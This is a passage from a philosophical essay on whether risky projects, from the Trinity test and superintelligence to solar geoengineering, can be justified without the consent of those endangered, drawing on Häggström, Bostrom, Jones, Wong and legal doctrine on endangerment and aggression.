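It is harder to explain on the *ex ante* view why anyone should pay Jeb so much. A one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so a person who cares only about expected value has no reason to prefer it to 50 cents in cash. If the airlines offered everybody a dollar instead, such a person would take it, and the airlines would then owe Jeb nothing more. Endörfer calls this result callous, and it is hard to disagree. He argues that a duty to help the injured doesn't solve the problem. If the duty is generous enough to make up for Jeb's loss, it also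 solves the *ex post* view's problem, and if it covers only the trip to hospital, Jeb is still much worse off than he needed to be.

Endörfer's answer to the point about risk aversion is less convincing. The point is that most people would want insurance against losing an arm. He replies that they would give it up for enough money, perhaps $10,000 each. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, while compensating the ten expected victims would cost about $5 million. He says contractualists can't object to the total, because they count only the cost to each individual payer. But if contractualism gives no grounds for objecting to wasting nearly $100 billion, that is a problem for the theory, whichever side of the dispute it supports.

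Death is different because no payment makes up for it. Endörfer accepts that the *ex post* view usually forbids an activity that will almost certainly kill somebody, unless a ban would cause more deaths. Suppose speeding ambulances will kill one person, while ambulances that obey the traffic rules will arrive too late to save two. The burdens on each side are equally serious, so the second life can break the tie in favor of speeding. A cold is a much less serious burden than death, so an ambulance may not run red lights to deliver medicine for one. If this is right, a developer must offer more than convenience or wealth to justify a risk of death, and ideally should be able to show that the technology will save lives.

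### The Trinity test

Physicists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, faced a real version of the island's gamble. Some of them feared that an explosion would make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) recounts that most of the project's physicists thought this very unlikely, but so much was at stake that three of them investigated. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller calculated that the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. They ended their report by warning that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, which made "further work on the subject highly desirable".

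The project detonated its first bomb in the Trinity test in July 1945. The atmosphere didn't ignite, and physicists now know that it couldn't have. Häggström objects that the people in charge didn't know this at the time. The report he cites as evidence is dated 1946, so it can't have made anyone hesitate before the test. Still, its authors probably weren't more certain before the test than they were a year later.

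The novelist Pearl Buck wrote in 1959, after interviewing the physicist Arthur Compton, that he would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of destroying the earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, rejected her account and insisted that the calculations showed ignition to be impossible, which would mean that nobody took such a gamble. But if Buck was right, then with roughly 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, Compton was prepared to accept up to about 6,900 expected deaths on behalf of a public that had never heard of the bomb.

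However, even a calculation that shows a disaster to be impossible may contain a mistake. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in the Pacific in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. The unexpected fallout caused a disputed number of deaths and seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Suppose there was a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious error in the ignition calculation, and a one-in-100 chance of ignition given such an error. The overall risk would have been one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. For dangers this remote, most of the risk may come from the chance that the experts are wrong, which their own formula can't measure.

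### The Faust parameter

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, sees the same pattern in AI. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it judged that the model probably couldn't yet copy itself and gather resources on its own, but said the risks needed further research. Häggström's paper, written in August 2025 just before the release of GPT-5, opens with a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge. The jump would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and his family, so almost anyone would refuse. Häggström concedes that a new AI model has much larger benefits than the jump, but it also endangers far more people, with a probability nobody knows.

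He doesn't demand zero risk. If the driver's manoeuvre had a 10^−30 chance of killing everyone in the car, objecting would be pointless. Crossing a street probably has a higher chance of setting off a global catastrophe, much as a driver's wrong turn in Sarajevo helped start the First World War. So the acceptable limit is above 10^−30, and one might try to find it by calculating expected deaths. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths, an appalling toll for one product.

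Häggström takes this figure seriously but doesn't treat it as decisive. Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss follows the same reasoning as Pascal's wager, which recommends believing in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Decision theorists still disagree about when this reasoning is sound. It also quickly leads to extreme results. Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates that 10^16 people could live on Earth in the future, and if they count too, the one-in-a-million risk means an expected loss of ten billion lives. Häggström has some sympathy for this way of thinking but considers it unnecessary when people alive today may be in danger.

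The computer scientist Scott Aaronson treats the limit as a matter of personal judgement. He defines a person's *Faust parameter* as the highest chance of human extinction they would accept in return for continued AI development. He puts his own at 2%, arguing that AI might save humanity from the many other things that threaten it. For eight billion people, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is well below the present risk, which he puts in double digits. He also says developers should have to show that a model is safe before they release it.

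His most useful warning is that repeated risks accumulate. If a company may take a 2% risk with one model, it can presumably take the same risk with the next, and so can its rivals. If the risks are independent, the chance that humanity survives 35 releases is 0.98^35, or about 49%. Aaronson's figure covers AI development as a whole, so the warning applies only when someone uses it for a single release. For the total risk from 35 releases to stay at 2%, each could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. The risks may not be independent, however. A few safe releases would be some evidence that the developers' methods work, though weaker evidence if later models are much more capable.

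### Risky surgery

The argument so far has assumed that doing nothing is safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, objects that about 170,000 people die every day, and that everyone now alive will die within decades unless something changes. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die, rather than to Russian roulette. Bostrom did much to make extinction risk a serious subject, so it is hard to accuse him of ignoring it.

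About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths, about as many as now occur in 16 months. If superintelligence could end most current deaths, delaying it by 16 months would lead to nearly as many deaths as the expected toll of the 1% risk. A developer who makes this argument is weighing lives against lives, as with the ambulance, rather than lives against convenience.

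Bostrom's simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that if superintelligence succeeded, medicine would hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or when *x* is below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the cutoff would fall to 1 − 40/60, or 33%, which is still far above Aaronson's 2%.

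Most people who want to slow down would accept superintelligence later if it were safer, so comparing launch only with never launching is too easy a test. Bostrom therefore also considers when to launch. Waiting lets researchers reduce the danger, but people go on dying in the meantime. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch, by the formula in Bostrom's appendix, is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of work would then remove about two percentage points of risk, and ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the gain. Reaching that point takes a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50%, while launching immediately is best if it starts at 10%.

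His more detailed models add discounting, better quality of life and some aversion to risk. In these models, the best course is often to reach the necessary capability quickly, then pause for months or a few years to study the finished system before deploying it. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work into secret or military programmes. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and in a preface to the online forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he advises readers not to fixate on the numbers.

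That advice is sensible, because the result depends most on assumptions made before the calculation. Bostrom counts only people who already exist, so the loss of all future generations doesn't affect the result. The simple model behind the 97% limit also values the thousandth year of life as highly as the next one. Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, and his later models give distant years less weight. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, doubts that people share these priorities. He thinks most people would find it crazy to be asked what chance of dying in 2030 they would accept for a thousand-year life. Their reaction is a reason not to attribute a 97% limit to them, though not a decisive one, since people may misjudge an unfamiliar bargain.

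### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023) reaches lower limits on acceptable risk when the benefit is mainly wealth. *The A.I. Dilemma* supposes, for illustration, that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year of use. In his model, society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because ten is the ratio of growth to risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000 per person, so a year of life starts out worth roughly six times a year's consumption.

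How quickly the value of life rises depends on how much people care about extra consumption once they are rich. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption brings the same benefit, consumption has to grow about 55-fold before the value of life reaches ten. That takes 40 years, during which the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about 33%. But if extra consumption loses its value faster (a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, compared with 1 for logarithmic utility), society should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. If the danger is 2% a year, the ratio is only five, so even people with logarithmic utility should stop at once.

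The one-in-three figure therefore depends on one fragile set of assumptions. In a second model, with a single risk at the start, the highest acceptable chance of extinction is 4.9% when the coefficient is 2, and 1.9% when it is 3. Even infinite consumption raises these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because there is a ceiling on how much wealth can improve a life. If AI produces 10% growth and also halves the death rate, the limits rise much more, to 29% and 26.5%. As Jones puts it, longer lives are in the same units as extinction risk. His model supports Bostrom's argument where AI extends life, but gives little support to a company whose main promise is prosperity.

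Jones also acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. The islanders would want to question this assumption. Anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is morally worse should set lower limits than he does.

Economists' and philosophers' models can also make a gamble look good by comparing it only with doing nothing. The project may still be indefensible if the company could get the same benefit more safely. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that Americans would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death, and that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the danger from AI is justified in most of the scenarios he considers. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. So even someone who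 accepts Bostrom's case for taking a large risk has reason to object if developers haven't first paid for precautions that would reduce it.

### A good bargain and the right to make it

Even if the precautions are in place and the gamble is in every living person's interest, that isn't enough to justify taking it without their consent, as Bostrom's own surgery analogy shows. A surgeon who operates on a conscious, competent patient without asking her has wronged her, even if the operation was her best chance and it succeeds. Doctors may act without asking when a patient is unconscious and can't wait, but the world's population can be asked. Bostrom could fairly answer that consulting people takes time, and that 170,000 lives are lost with each day of delay if a safe system is ready to save them. That would be a reason to ask quickly, and perhaps to accept a less thorough consent procedure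 than the one surgeons use.

Contractualists can explain the surgeon's mistake without giving up their theory. Endörfer describes a man who loads five rounds into a six-chamber revolver, fires at a stranger's legs and pays full compensation for any wound. Even if he is compensated, the stranger can object to the conduct itself and so reject a principle that permits it. Otherwise, in Peter Railton's phrase, compensation would become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others". The same objection applies to benefits given in advance, since a company could give each islander five good years and still treat their lives as its own to risk.

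The company is also a poor judge of whether the benefits justify the risk. It collects profits and prestige that the islanders don't share, and it supplies many of the estimates used to decide. Small changes in those estimates matter a lot. In Jones's first model, raising the annual risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from continuing for 40 years to stopping today.

Banning superintelligence, like launching it, means making a decision on other people's behalf. A dying woman who would gladly take a 50% risk has as much reason to complain about a ban as a healthy teenager does about a launch. Bostrom thinks that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, and that a policy that prioritises the worst off would speed it up.

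His formula shows how far apart the best launch dates can be for different people. If safety work again removes a tenth of the risk each year, people with an average of eight years left do best if the launch comes when the risk is about 54%, while people with 60 years left should wait until it falls to about 13%. That fall takes more than 13 years, by which time about four in five of the first group would be dead. No date is best for both groups, and each would be right about its own interests.

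## What consent to a shared risk could mean

If a dying woman and a healthy teenager want different launch dates, it seems respectful to ask them both. Doctors now routinely ask their patients. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes an older medical ethos in which patients trusted the doctor to know best, and says the duty to ask became dominant only during the 20th century. In medical research, the Nuremberg Code responded to Nazi experiments by making a subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential".

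### What a patient has and an islander lacks

A surgeon has a patient's informed consent if she has told him the risks and benefits, he understands what she is proposing, and nobody has forced or tricked him into agreeing. He must also be free to refuse, and if he does, she doesn't operate.

The company on the island could meet some of these conditions, for example by publishing its 1% estimate, but a real developer may not know the odds. Asveld (2006) argues in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice* that not knowing the odds is a bigger problem for technology than for medicine. Researchers test a drug under controlled conditions and doctors give it for a narrow purpose, while most new technologies enter society without such controls.

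According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a person needs to understand only that he is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he is being asked to consent to. An islander can therefore consent to the risk without knowing how the machine works, just as a patient can consent to surgery without knowing how to operate.

A patient can refuse surgery without depriving anyone else of it, but an islander can't refuse the risk in the same way. If she refuses, either the company goes ahead and endangers her anyway, or it stops and 999,999 other people lose the benefits. Wong adds in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that if nobody can opt out, it is unclear how anyone's agreement could be voluntary.

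Asveld also points out that patients rarely question whether health is worth having, so a doctor only needs to discuss the treatment, whereas people do question what technologies are for. Opponents of 3G phone masts complained that the masts served only luxury and called them "games-antennas for addicted consumers". An islander might likewise accept the 1% risk but reject the company's idea of a better life. Asveld concludes that consent to technology needs a more extensive procedure than consent to surgery, covering the choices made before development begins, but that each individual should have less power over the outcome.

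### The veto dilemma

Sven Ove Hansson, who defended risk-taking as a fair exchange, describes a dilemma about informed consent that Häggström applies to AI. If everyone affected has a veto, projects that affect many people can't go ahead. Otherwise, some people will bear the risk without any right to opt out, and Hansson thinks it is wrong to call that informed consent.

The first half of the dilemma holds even if hardly anyone would refuse. If each islander has a one in 100,000 chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that nobody in a population of a million refuses is (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000,000, or about one in 22,000.

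Requiring unanimous consent would be an absurd way to decide whether to build a railway. It is less absurd for a machine that might kill everyone, and an islander could reasonably say that such a project should be nearly impossible to approve. But the same rule could also block precautions. If a volcano threatens the island and only the machine can stop it, one islander can veto running the machine and another, equally affected, can veto leaving it off. A unanimity rule therefore needs a default for when people disagree, and they are unlikely to agree unanimously on what it should be.

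Hansson also objects that consent procedures ask people to accept or reject a finished proposal. The islanders might prefer a smaller machine, a site far out at sea, or ten more years of testing, but a yes-or-no form gives them no way to say so.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius, whom Häggström also cites, thinks collective informed consent is possible without giving everyone a veto. Suppose some people can survive only by using a piece of land that means nothing to its owner. It would be strange to let the owner veto this just because the land is hers. Varelius therefore proposes that, where vetoes are inappropriate, each person's say should depend on how much she has at stake.

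The proposal works well when a few people have much more to lose than everyone else. In the original island case, everyone risks their life, so it gives them roughly equal votes. In the version with a billion overseas customers, it may not protect the islanders. If votes were proportional to the money value of each person's stake, an islander would have 100,000 votes and a customer 101. The customers would win by 101 billion votes to 100 billion, the same result as adding up expected costs and benefits. Varelius could give survival far more weight than convenience, but enough customers would still outvote the islanders.

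Häggström accepts that consent as practised in medicine doesn't suit engineering projects on this scale, but he denies that AI companies may therefore do as they like. He thinks they need collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In August 2025, he thought neither condition was met.

### Substitutes for asking

To avoid the dilemma, the company might argue that the islanders tacitly consented by staying on the island after it announced the project. David Hume answered a similar argument about obedience to governments. He said that a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep doesn't consent to the captain's rule just because he doesn't jump into the sea. Staying would be better evidence of consent if the company offered everyone free passage and an equally good home elsewhere, but if the project endangered all of humanity, there would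 be nowhere safe to move.

Buying the company's products isn't much better evidence of consent. An islander who boycotts the company faces the same 1% risk as its best customer, so a purchase doesn't show that the buyer accepts the risk. Boycotting can also become difficult. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that people could live without the internet in 1990, but by 2023 would have had trouble finding a job or a house without it. A customer who knows that her money pays for the dangerous machine may have a weaker complaint than a neighbour who buys nothing, but her purchase doesn't weaken the neighbour's complaint.

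The company could also infer consent from other risks the islanders take. Suppose they all ride motorcycles, at a 1% lifetime risk of death. Wong uses the term implied consent for the inference that people who have accepted one technology have implicitly accepted others of similar risk. He objects that it assumes that risk can be measured objectively and that people's values stay the same across different parts of life. A rider chooses when to ride and can sell the motorcycle, and her death wouldn't kill everyone else on the island. Wong also warns that this method gives power to the experts who decide which risks are alike, because they could then declare that the public has consented without consulting the public.

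*Hypothetical consent* means what people would agree to under suitable conditions. The company might argue that any rational islander would accept an expected gain of 4.55 years. Ronald Dworkin objected to such arguments because a hypothetical agreement isn't an agreement, so it can't bind anyone as a real one would. As Wong explains, a defender can reply that the imagined procedure expresses values such as fairness. But then those values justify the decision, and hypothetical consent adds nothing to the company's claim that the project is a good bargain.

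It also isn't obvious what a rational islander would choose, and the company doesn't need to guess because it can ask her. Wong notes that geoengineering could change the conditions for a good life, about which reasonable people disagree. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about AI, that many people would oppose making work or death obsolete. An islander who thinks a natural lifespan is part of a good life might turn down extra years without having miscalculated.

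Suppose the company does ask all the islanders, and offers $10,000 to each one who signs. If the machine will run only when everybody has signed, the islanders can really bargain, but each still has a veto and can charge for it. If the project is worth $20 billion to the company and the other signatures cost about $10 billion, the last islander to sign could demand nearly all of the remaining $10 billion. The company might instead say that it will run the machine whatever people answer and pay only those who sign. Then even an islander who would give everything she owns to stop the project has reason to sign, because refusing would leave her in the same danger without the $10,000, so her signature shows only that she wants the money.

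The islanders might be grateful afterwards, but that wouldn't mean they had consented. In the LessWrong post, the short-sighted author imagines a stranger grabbing him in a dark alley, drugging him and performing laser surgery on his eyes. Even if the operation went perfectly and he enjoyed his new eyesight, he would be unhappy that the stranger had taken away his ability to choose for himself, and he could still call the police.

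Gratitude is even weaker evidence on the island. However bad the gamble was, a million people may thank the company if the project succeeds, and no one will survive to blame it if the project fails. People sometimes thank their parents for vaccinations they screamed about as children, and that is some evidence that the parents judged well. But the parents already had authority over the child, and the company can't acquire similar authority by promising that everyone will thank it later.

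### Children, strangers and people not yet born

Parents can consent to a risky operation for a young child because the operation is for the child's benefit and the parents can refuse it. On the island, a father who refuses can't keep his daughter out of danger. A father who agrees may be consenting for her, but not for other people's children. Even if every adult signed, the company would need a separate justification for endangering the children.

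The LessWrong post says AI developers are betting the lives of, among others, people who have never owned a computer and people who have never heard of the technology. Someone who has never heard of it can't consent by keeping quiet, because she doesn't know there is anything to consent to. On the island, the company can solve this problem by sending someone to her village to tell her. Reaching eight billion people would be much harder, though not impossible in principle.

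According to Wong, it is impossible to get explicit consent from people who don't exist yet. Gunderson (2008), in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, thinks that the debate over future generations' consent to inherited genetic changes rests on philosophical confusion, and that informed consent therefore gives no reason to restrict such changes. This seems right as far as consent goes. If nobody could act without the agreement of future people, both burning coal and building a sea wall would be forbidden. Future people can still be badly harmed, and it is better to object to that harm than to their lack of consent.

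If the island project kills everyone, the islanders' descendants will never be born, so none of them will be able to complain that they didn't consent. A theory based only on missing consent would therefore leave out the loss of all later generations, which many people think is the worst thing about extinction.

### Solar geoengineering

Häggström suggests that geoengineering may be the closest analogy in the literature to deploying superhuman AI, because it could affect virtually everyone. The best-known solar method imitates volcanic eruptions by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, average global temperature fell by slightly more than half a degree Celsius, according to Infostart's *Klímavédelem* (2026). Doing this deliberately could help one region and bring floods or drought to another, and no country could keep the particles out of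 its own skies.

The Oxford Principles, an influential set of guidelines for geoengineering, say that researchers should notify, consult and "ideally obtain the prior informed consent" of those affected. Wong argues that getting everyone's explicit consent to spraying particles into the stratosphere is practically impossible. Withdrawing consent would also be dangerous. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes "termination shock", the rapid warming that could follow if decades of spraying suddenly stopped. A patient can usually leave a drug trial, but people born into a world that depends on spraying might have no safe way to end it.

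Wong thinks the demand for explicit consent reflects one ideal of democracy, in which everyone affected takes part in the decision. People who prefer representative democracy might accept hypothetical consent to the institutions that decide, so he doesn't conclude that geoengineering must be illegitimate. He is right that a lack of explicit consent doesn't prove a decision illegitimate. But given his own criticisms of hypothetical consent, it would be clearer to say that the representatives had authority, without calling this consent.

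These questions arose in practice with SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment meant eventually to release a small amount of material about 20 kilometres up and study how the particles behaved. The team proposed making the first balloon flight in June 2021 from Kiruna in northern Sweden, part of the homeland of the Indigenous Saami people. The Keutsch Group, the Harvard laboratory behind the project, said this flight would have tested only equipment and released no particles. It cited estimates of more than 300 stratospheric balloon flights in 2019.

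The Saami Council's *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights* objected that nobody had consulted the Saami or Swedish society at large, and warned that the technology could have catastrophic consequences. The Council's *Petition* conceded that the testing itself might have little or no effect on the environment. The Council opposed the testing as a first step towards making the technology acceptable, and rejected the aim, which it saw as making humans the masters of nature. A better safety briefing wouldn't have answered that objection, so Asveld's contrast with medicine applies here.

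It matters what the Saami would have been consenting to. The equipment test posed almost no physical risk, so consent to risk was hardly an issue. If the question was whether to move towards deployment, everyone on Earth had a stake in it. Wong reports the argument that research creates "institutional momentum" towards deployment. That is plausible but hard to measure, and if research makes deployment only slightly more likely, allowing a veto on that basis brings back the problem of paralysis.

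The Saami also had a more specific claim, because the flight would start from their homeland. Amnesty International (2025) distinguishes three levels of participation in decisions: information, consultation, and free, prior and informed consent. The Council had received notice early in 2021 but said no consultation had taken place. Wong quotes Kyle Whyte's view that early research of this kind needs a consent process that follows Indigenous peoples' own laws and ways of deciding. This is a claim to collective self-government, so it doesn't give each Saami person a veto. However, Saami consent couldn't authorise anything on behalf of people elsewhere.

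In March 2021 the Swedish Space Corporation and Harvard called off that year's flight. The project's advisory committee recommended suspending test flights in Sweden until it could make a final recommendation based on public engagement that included Indigenous people. No test flight took place, and Harvard ended the project in March 2024. Harvey (2024), in *Harvard shuts down geoengineering experiment*, attributed the lack of field tests to opposition from environmentalists and Indigenous residents. Frank Keutsch, who led the research, gave a different explanation, and both may be true. According to Scientific American, he told E&E News that it was time for other avenues of research.

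In practice, the Council came close to having a veto in Sweden. The Global Resilience Institute's *An Indigenous Group’s Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice* reports that some scientists replied that failing to do the research could be riskier than doing it. Ken Caldeira, a climate scientist, thought the world might one day need solar geoengineering urgently. If he is right, people in the countries worst hit by heat also had an interest in the experiment, but nobody asked them before stopping it, just as nobody asked them about the greenhouse gas emissions that are warming the planet. Blocking geoengineering for lack of consent leaves people exposed to the risks of warming, which they never agreed to either.

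The climate economist Gernot Wagner warned that when responsible researchers withdraw, they leave room for irresponsible ones (Temple, in *Harvard has halted its long-planned atmospheric geoengineering experiment*). By then Make Sunsets, a small American company that launches balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits", had already acted without waiting for anyone's consent. ETC Group, which campaigns against geoengineering, says the company's illegal open-air experiments in Mexico led the country to ban such experiments. A few balloons can't have changed Mexico's climate noticeably, but as with the tenant and the load-bearing wall, the country could object that the decision wasn't the company's to make. Mexico can forbid launches from its own territory, but it can't keep out particles released elsewhere. Make Sunsets may be more likely to stop for lack of money than for lack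 of consent. Kloosterman (2026), in *What happened to Make Sunsets?*, reported in December that it had 13 months of cash left.

Stardust, an Israeli-American company founded in 2023, is much better funded, having raised $75 million, and hopes to sell its system to governments, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Infostart reports that the company doesn't plan to deploy the technology itself and says governments would decide. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, has said it won't run field tests until specific rules exist (Infobae's *Geoingeniería solar* (2026)). IO+ reported in March 2026 that outdoor experiments could begin as early as April, which is hard to reconcile with that promise.

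If Stardust keeps its promise, it will be in a much better position than Make Sunsets, but it still won't have the consent of the people affected. Stardust hadn't disclosed what its particles were made of when Infobae reported on it in April, although Yedvab said it would within months. Without that information, nobody could give informed consent to releasing them. Yedvab compares the rules he wants with the regulation of medicines. But patients can refuse a drug that a regulator has approved, while nobody can refuse particles that a government has approved for the stratosphere, including people in other countries who had no part in choosing that government.

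### What individual consent can do

Individual consent works best when a company can confine the danger to people who accept it. Suppose the island company moves its machine to an uninhabited rock, far enough away that an accident could kill only the 200 engineers there. If they know the odds, agree freely and can leave, the company has a good answer to any complaint that it put them at risk. Hansson accepts that informed consent may apply to a company's dealings with individual employees and customers. A developer who could test a technology this way but chooses to test it on everyone needs a very good reason.

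Consent also matters when the danger can't be contained, because it affects who still has grounds to complain. Suppose 900,000 adult islanders freely agree to the original project, and the other 100,000 people are children or adults who refuse. Those who agreed have given up at least part of their complaint, while the rest have kept all of theirs. The majority's agreement may show that the project is popular, but it doesn't reduce the danger to the others, and one person can't waive another person's right.

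Even unanimous consent might not be enough. Wong cites Stephen Gardiner's point that consent can't normally justify slavery, and some people would say the same about gambling with the survival of a whole community.

A lack of consent isn't always decisive, either. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that the basic argument would also condemn industrialisation, and the post concedes that the world can't hold a referendum on every invention. Steam engines changed the lives of people who never agreed to them, and some of those people had reason to complain, but it doesn't follow that each of them should have been able to stop the technology. How much a complaint counts depends on how grave the danger is and why the risk is being taken. The islanders' complaint is unusually serious because they could all die.

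Wong recounts that in 2009 Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, who research geoengineering ethics, wanted informed consent to be one of the guidelines for geoengineering research. By 2013 they had replaced it with decisions by legitimate political institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their moral rights. Unlike individual consent, permission from such an institution is supposed to hold even for people who said no.

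## Whether imposing risk is aggression

The company has neither the islanders' consent nor permission from any institution that represents them. Surgery without consent is battery even when it goes well, so endangering people without consent might seem to be an attack too. Whether it is one matters because people may usually answer an attack with force, without waiting for a court, while someone who suffers a lesser wrong normally has to complain, sue or vote.

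### Libertarian theory

Libertarians put more weight on the word "aggression" than anyone else. Econlib summarises the economist Murray Rothbard's *non-aggression principle* as forbidding everyone, including governments, from being the first to use or threaten physical violence against other people or their property. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), Rothbard called law "the social embodiment of violence". On that view, making an act illegal permits people to use violence against whoever does it, which is justified for aggression but not for mere lying.

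Rothbard read "threat" narrowly. He held that people may use force only against an invasion of person or property or, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, a "direct, overt threat" of one, as when a mugger draws a gun and demands your wallet. The danger also has to be imminent, because he feared that allowing force against vague or distant threats would give almost any tyranny an excuse. He would let the islanders fight off a raiding party, but not shut down a laboratory merely because its work might one day be dangerous.

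The day the company throws the switch is a harder case. The act is overt, and any disaster would follow at once. Only the certainty of harm is missing, and Rothbard's test concerns how visible and near a threat is but doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. But he also wanted anyone who complains of an invasion to prove it beyond reasonable doubt, which nobody can do with a 1% risk. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), from the same issue of the *Cato Journal*, treats the burden of argument as an open question, and Häggström would put it on the developer.

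David Friedman (1995), himself a libertarian, argues in *The Machinery of Freedom* that an absolute principle against aggression fails when applied to risk. Most people think you may knock the revolver out of someone's hand if he is playing Russian roulette with your life. But if a one-in-six chance of shooting you is aggression, an absolute principle seems to make a one-in-a-million chance aggression too. A pilot would then commit aggression against everyone whose house his plane might hit.

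This is the problem of paralysis again, and it is worse for libertarians than for others who believe in a right against risk. McCarthy can say that making toast slightly infringes the neighbours' rights but is still permissible. Under the non-aggression principle, people may use force against any infringement, so the neighbours could use force to stop someone from making toast.

Radio waves cross everyone's land, but Rothbard denied that they invade it, because they are invisible and harmless and don't interfere with the owner's use. *Libertarianism and Pollution* objects that this reasoning doesn't exempt most smoke, noise and light, which people can detect. And if owners have an absolute right to control their land, the strength of a laser beam aimed at it shouldn't matter. Rothbard's test doesn't work for risk either. Suppose someone plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person and the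 chamber is empty. Judged by its result, the act didn't interfere with anything the sleeper was doing, so it violated no rights. Judging the act before the trigger is pulled raises Nozick's problem of deciding how much risk counts as an invasion.

### Criminal law

Criminal law works better here because it has separate offences for assaulting people and endangering them. The Model Penal Code is a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on. Its main forms of assault are injuring someone purposely, knowingly or recklessly, trying to injure them, and trying by physical menace to make them fear imminent serious injury. Someone who does none of these things may still have committed *reckless endangerment*, which requires only that they recklessly do something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious injury.

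Under the Code, a person is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and doing so departs grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. He is negligent if he should have noticed the risk but didn't. The Code presumes recklessness and danger when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he thinks it is loaded, so Steigleder's man with the empty pistol would probably be guilty of endangerment, which is only a misdemeanour. But if the victim dies, extreme recklessness can amount to murder, as Pennsylvania's highest court held in 1946 in the case of a teenager who shot his friend in a version of Russian roulette.

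The island company would be a plausible defendant. It knows about the risk, and a 1% risk is substantial when a million lives depend on it. Its defence would be that the benefits justify the risk, and the court would have to weigh one against the other. People who call the project aggression often hope to avoid that weighing, because we condemn a mugging without asking whether the mugger had a good use for the money.

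### International law

Aggression has a narrower meaning between states. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. UN General Assembly Resolution 3314 (1974) defines aggression as a state's use of *armed* force against another state, and lists examples such as invasion, bombardment, blockade and sending armed bands across a border. Pollution and dangerous research aren't on the list. The first state to use armed force in breach of the Charter is presumptively the aggressor, although the Security Council may decide otherwise. A state that bombed a laboratory in another state because it considered the research aggression could therefore be the presumptive aggressor itself.

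A separate rule covers harm that crosses borders without an attack. In the early 20th century, a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, sent sulphur dioxide into Washington State, where it damaged crops and trees. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes fumes to injure another state's territory, if the injury is serious and shown by clear and convincing evidence. The tribunal made Canada pay compensation and set rules for running the smelter, but it didn't treat Canada as an aggressor or close the smelter.

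The Trail tribunal dealt with damage that farmers could show, so its ruling offers little guidance on a project that will probably do no damage at all. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts and codifies international law, addressed such risks in its 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm. The articles expressly cover "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm", which fits the island project well if an accident could reach the neighbours. The state where the project takes place should require prior authorisation for it, have the risk assessed, and notify and consult the states it might affect. But the articles aren't a treaty, and if consultation fails, the home state may still let the project go ahead as long as it takes the neighbours' interests into account. The articles don't protect the islanders themselves, because the risk to them doesn't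 cross a border.

The dispute over French nuclear testing shows how close a complaint about imposed risk can come to a charge of aggression. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric tests in the Pacific. Australia argued that fallout landing on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty. This resembles a charge of invasion, but Australia asked for a court order and claimed no right of self-defence. While the case was pending, the court told France to avoid tests that would drop fallout on the two countries, but France kept testing. In 1974, after France announced that it had finished atmospheric testing, the court found that there was nothing left to decide, so it never ruled on whether the fallout had been unlawful.

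### The argument that building AGI is aggression

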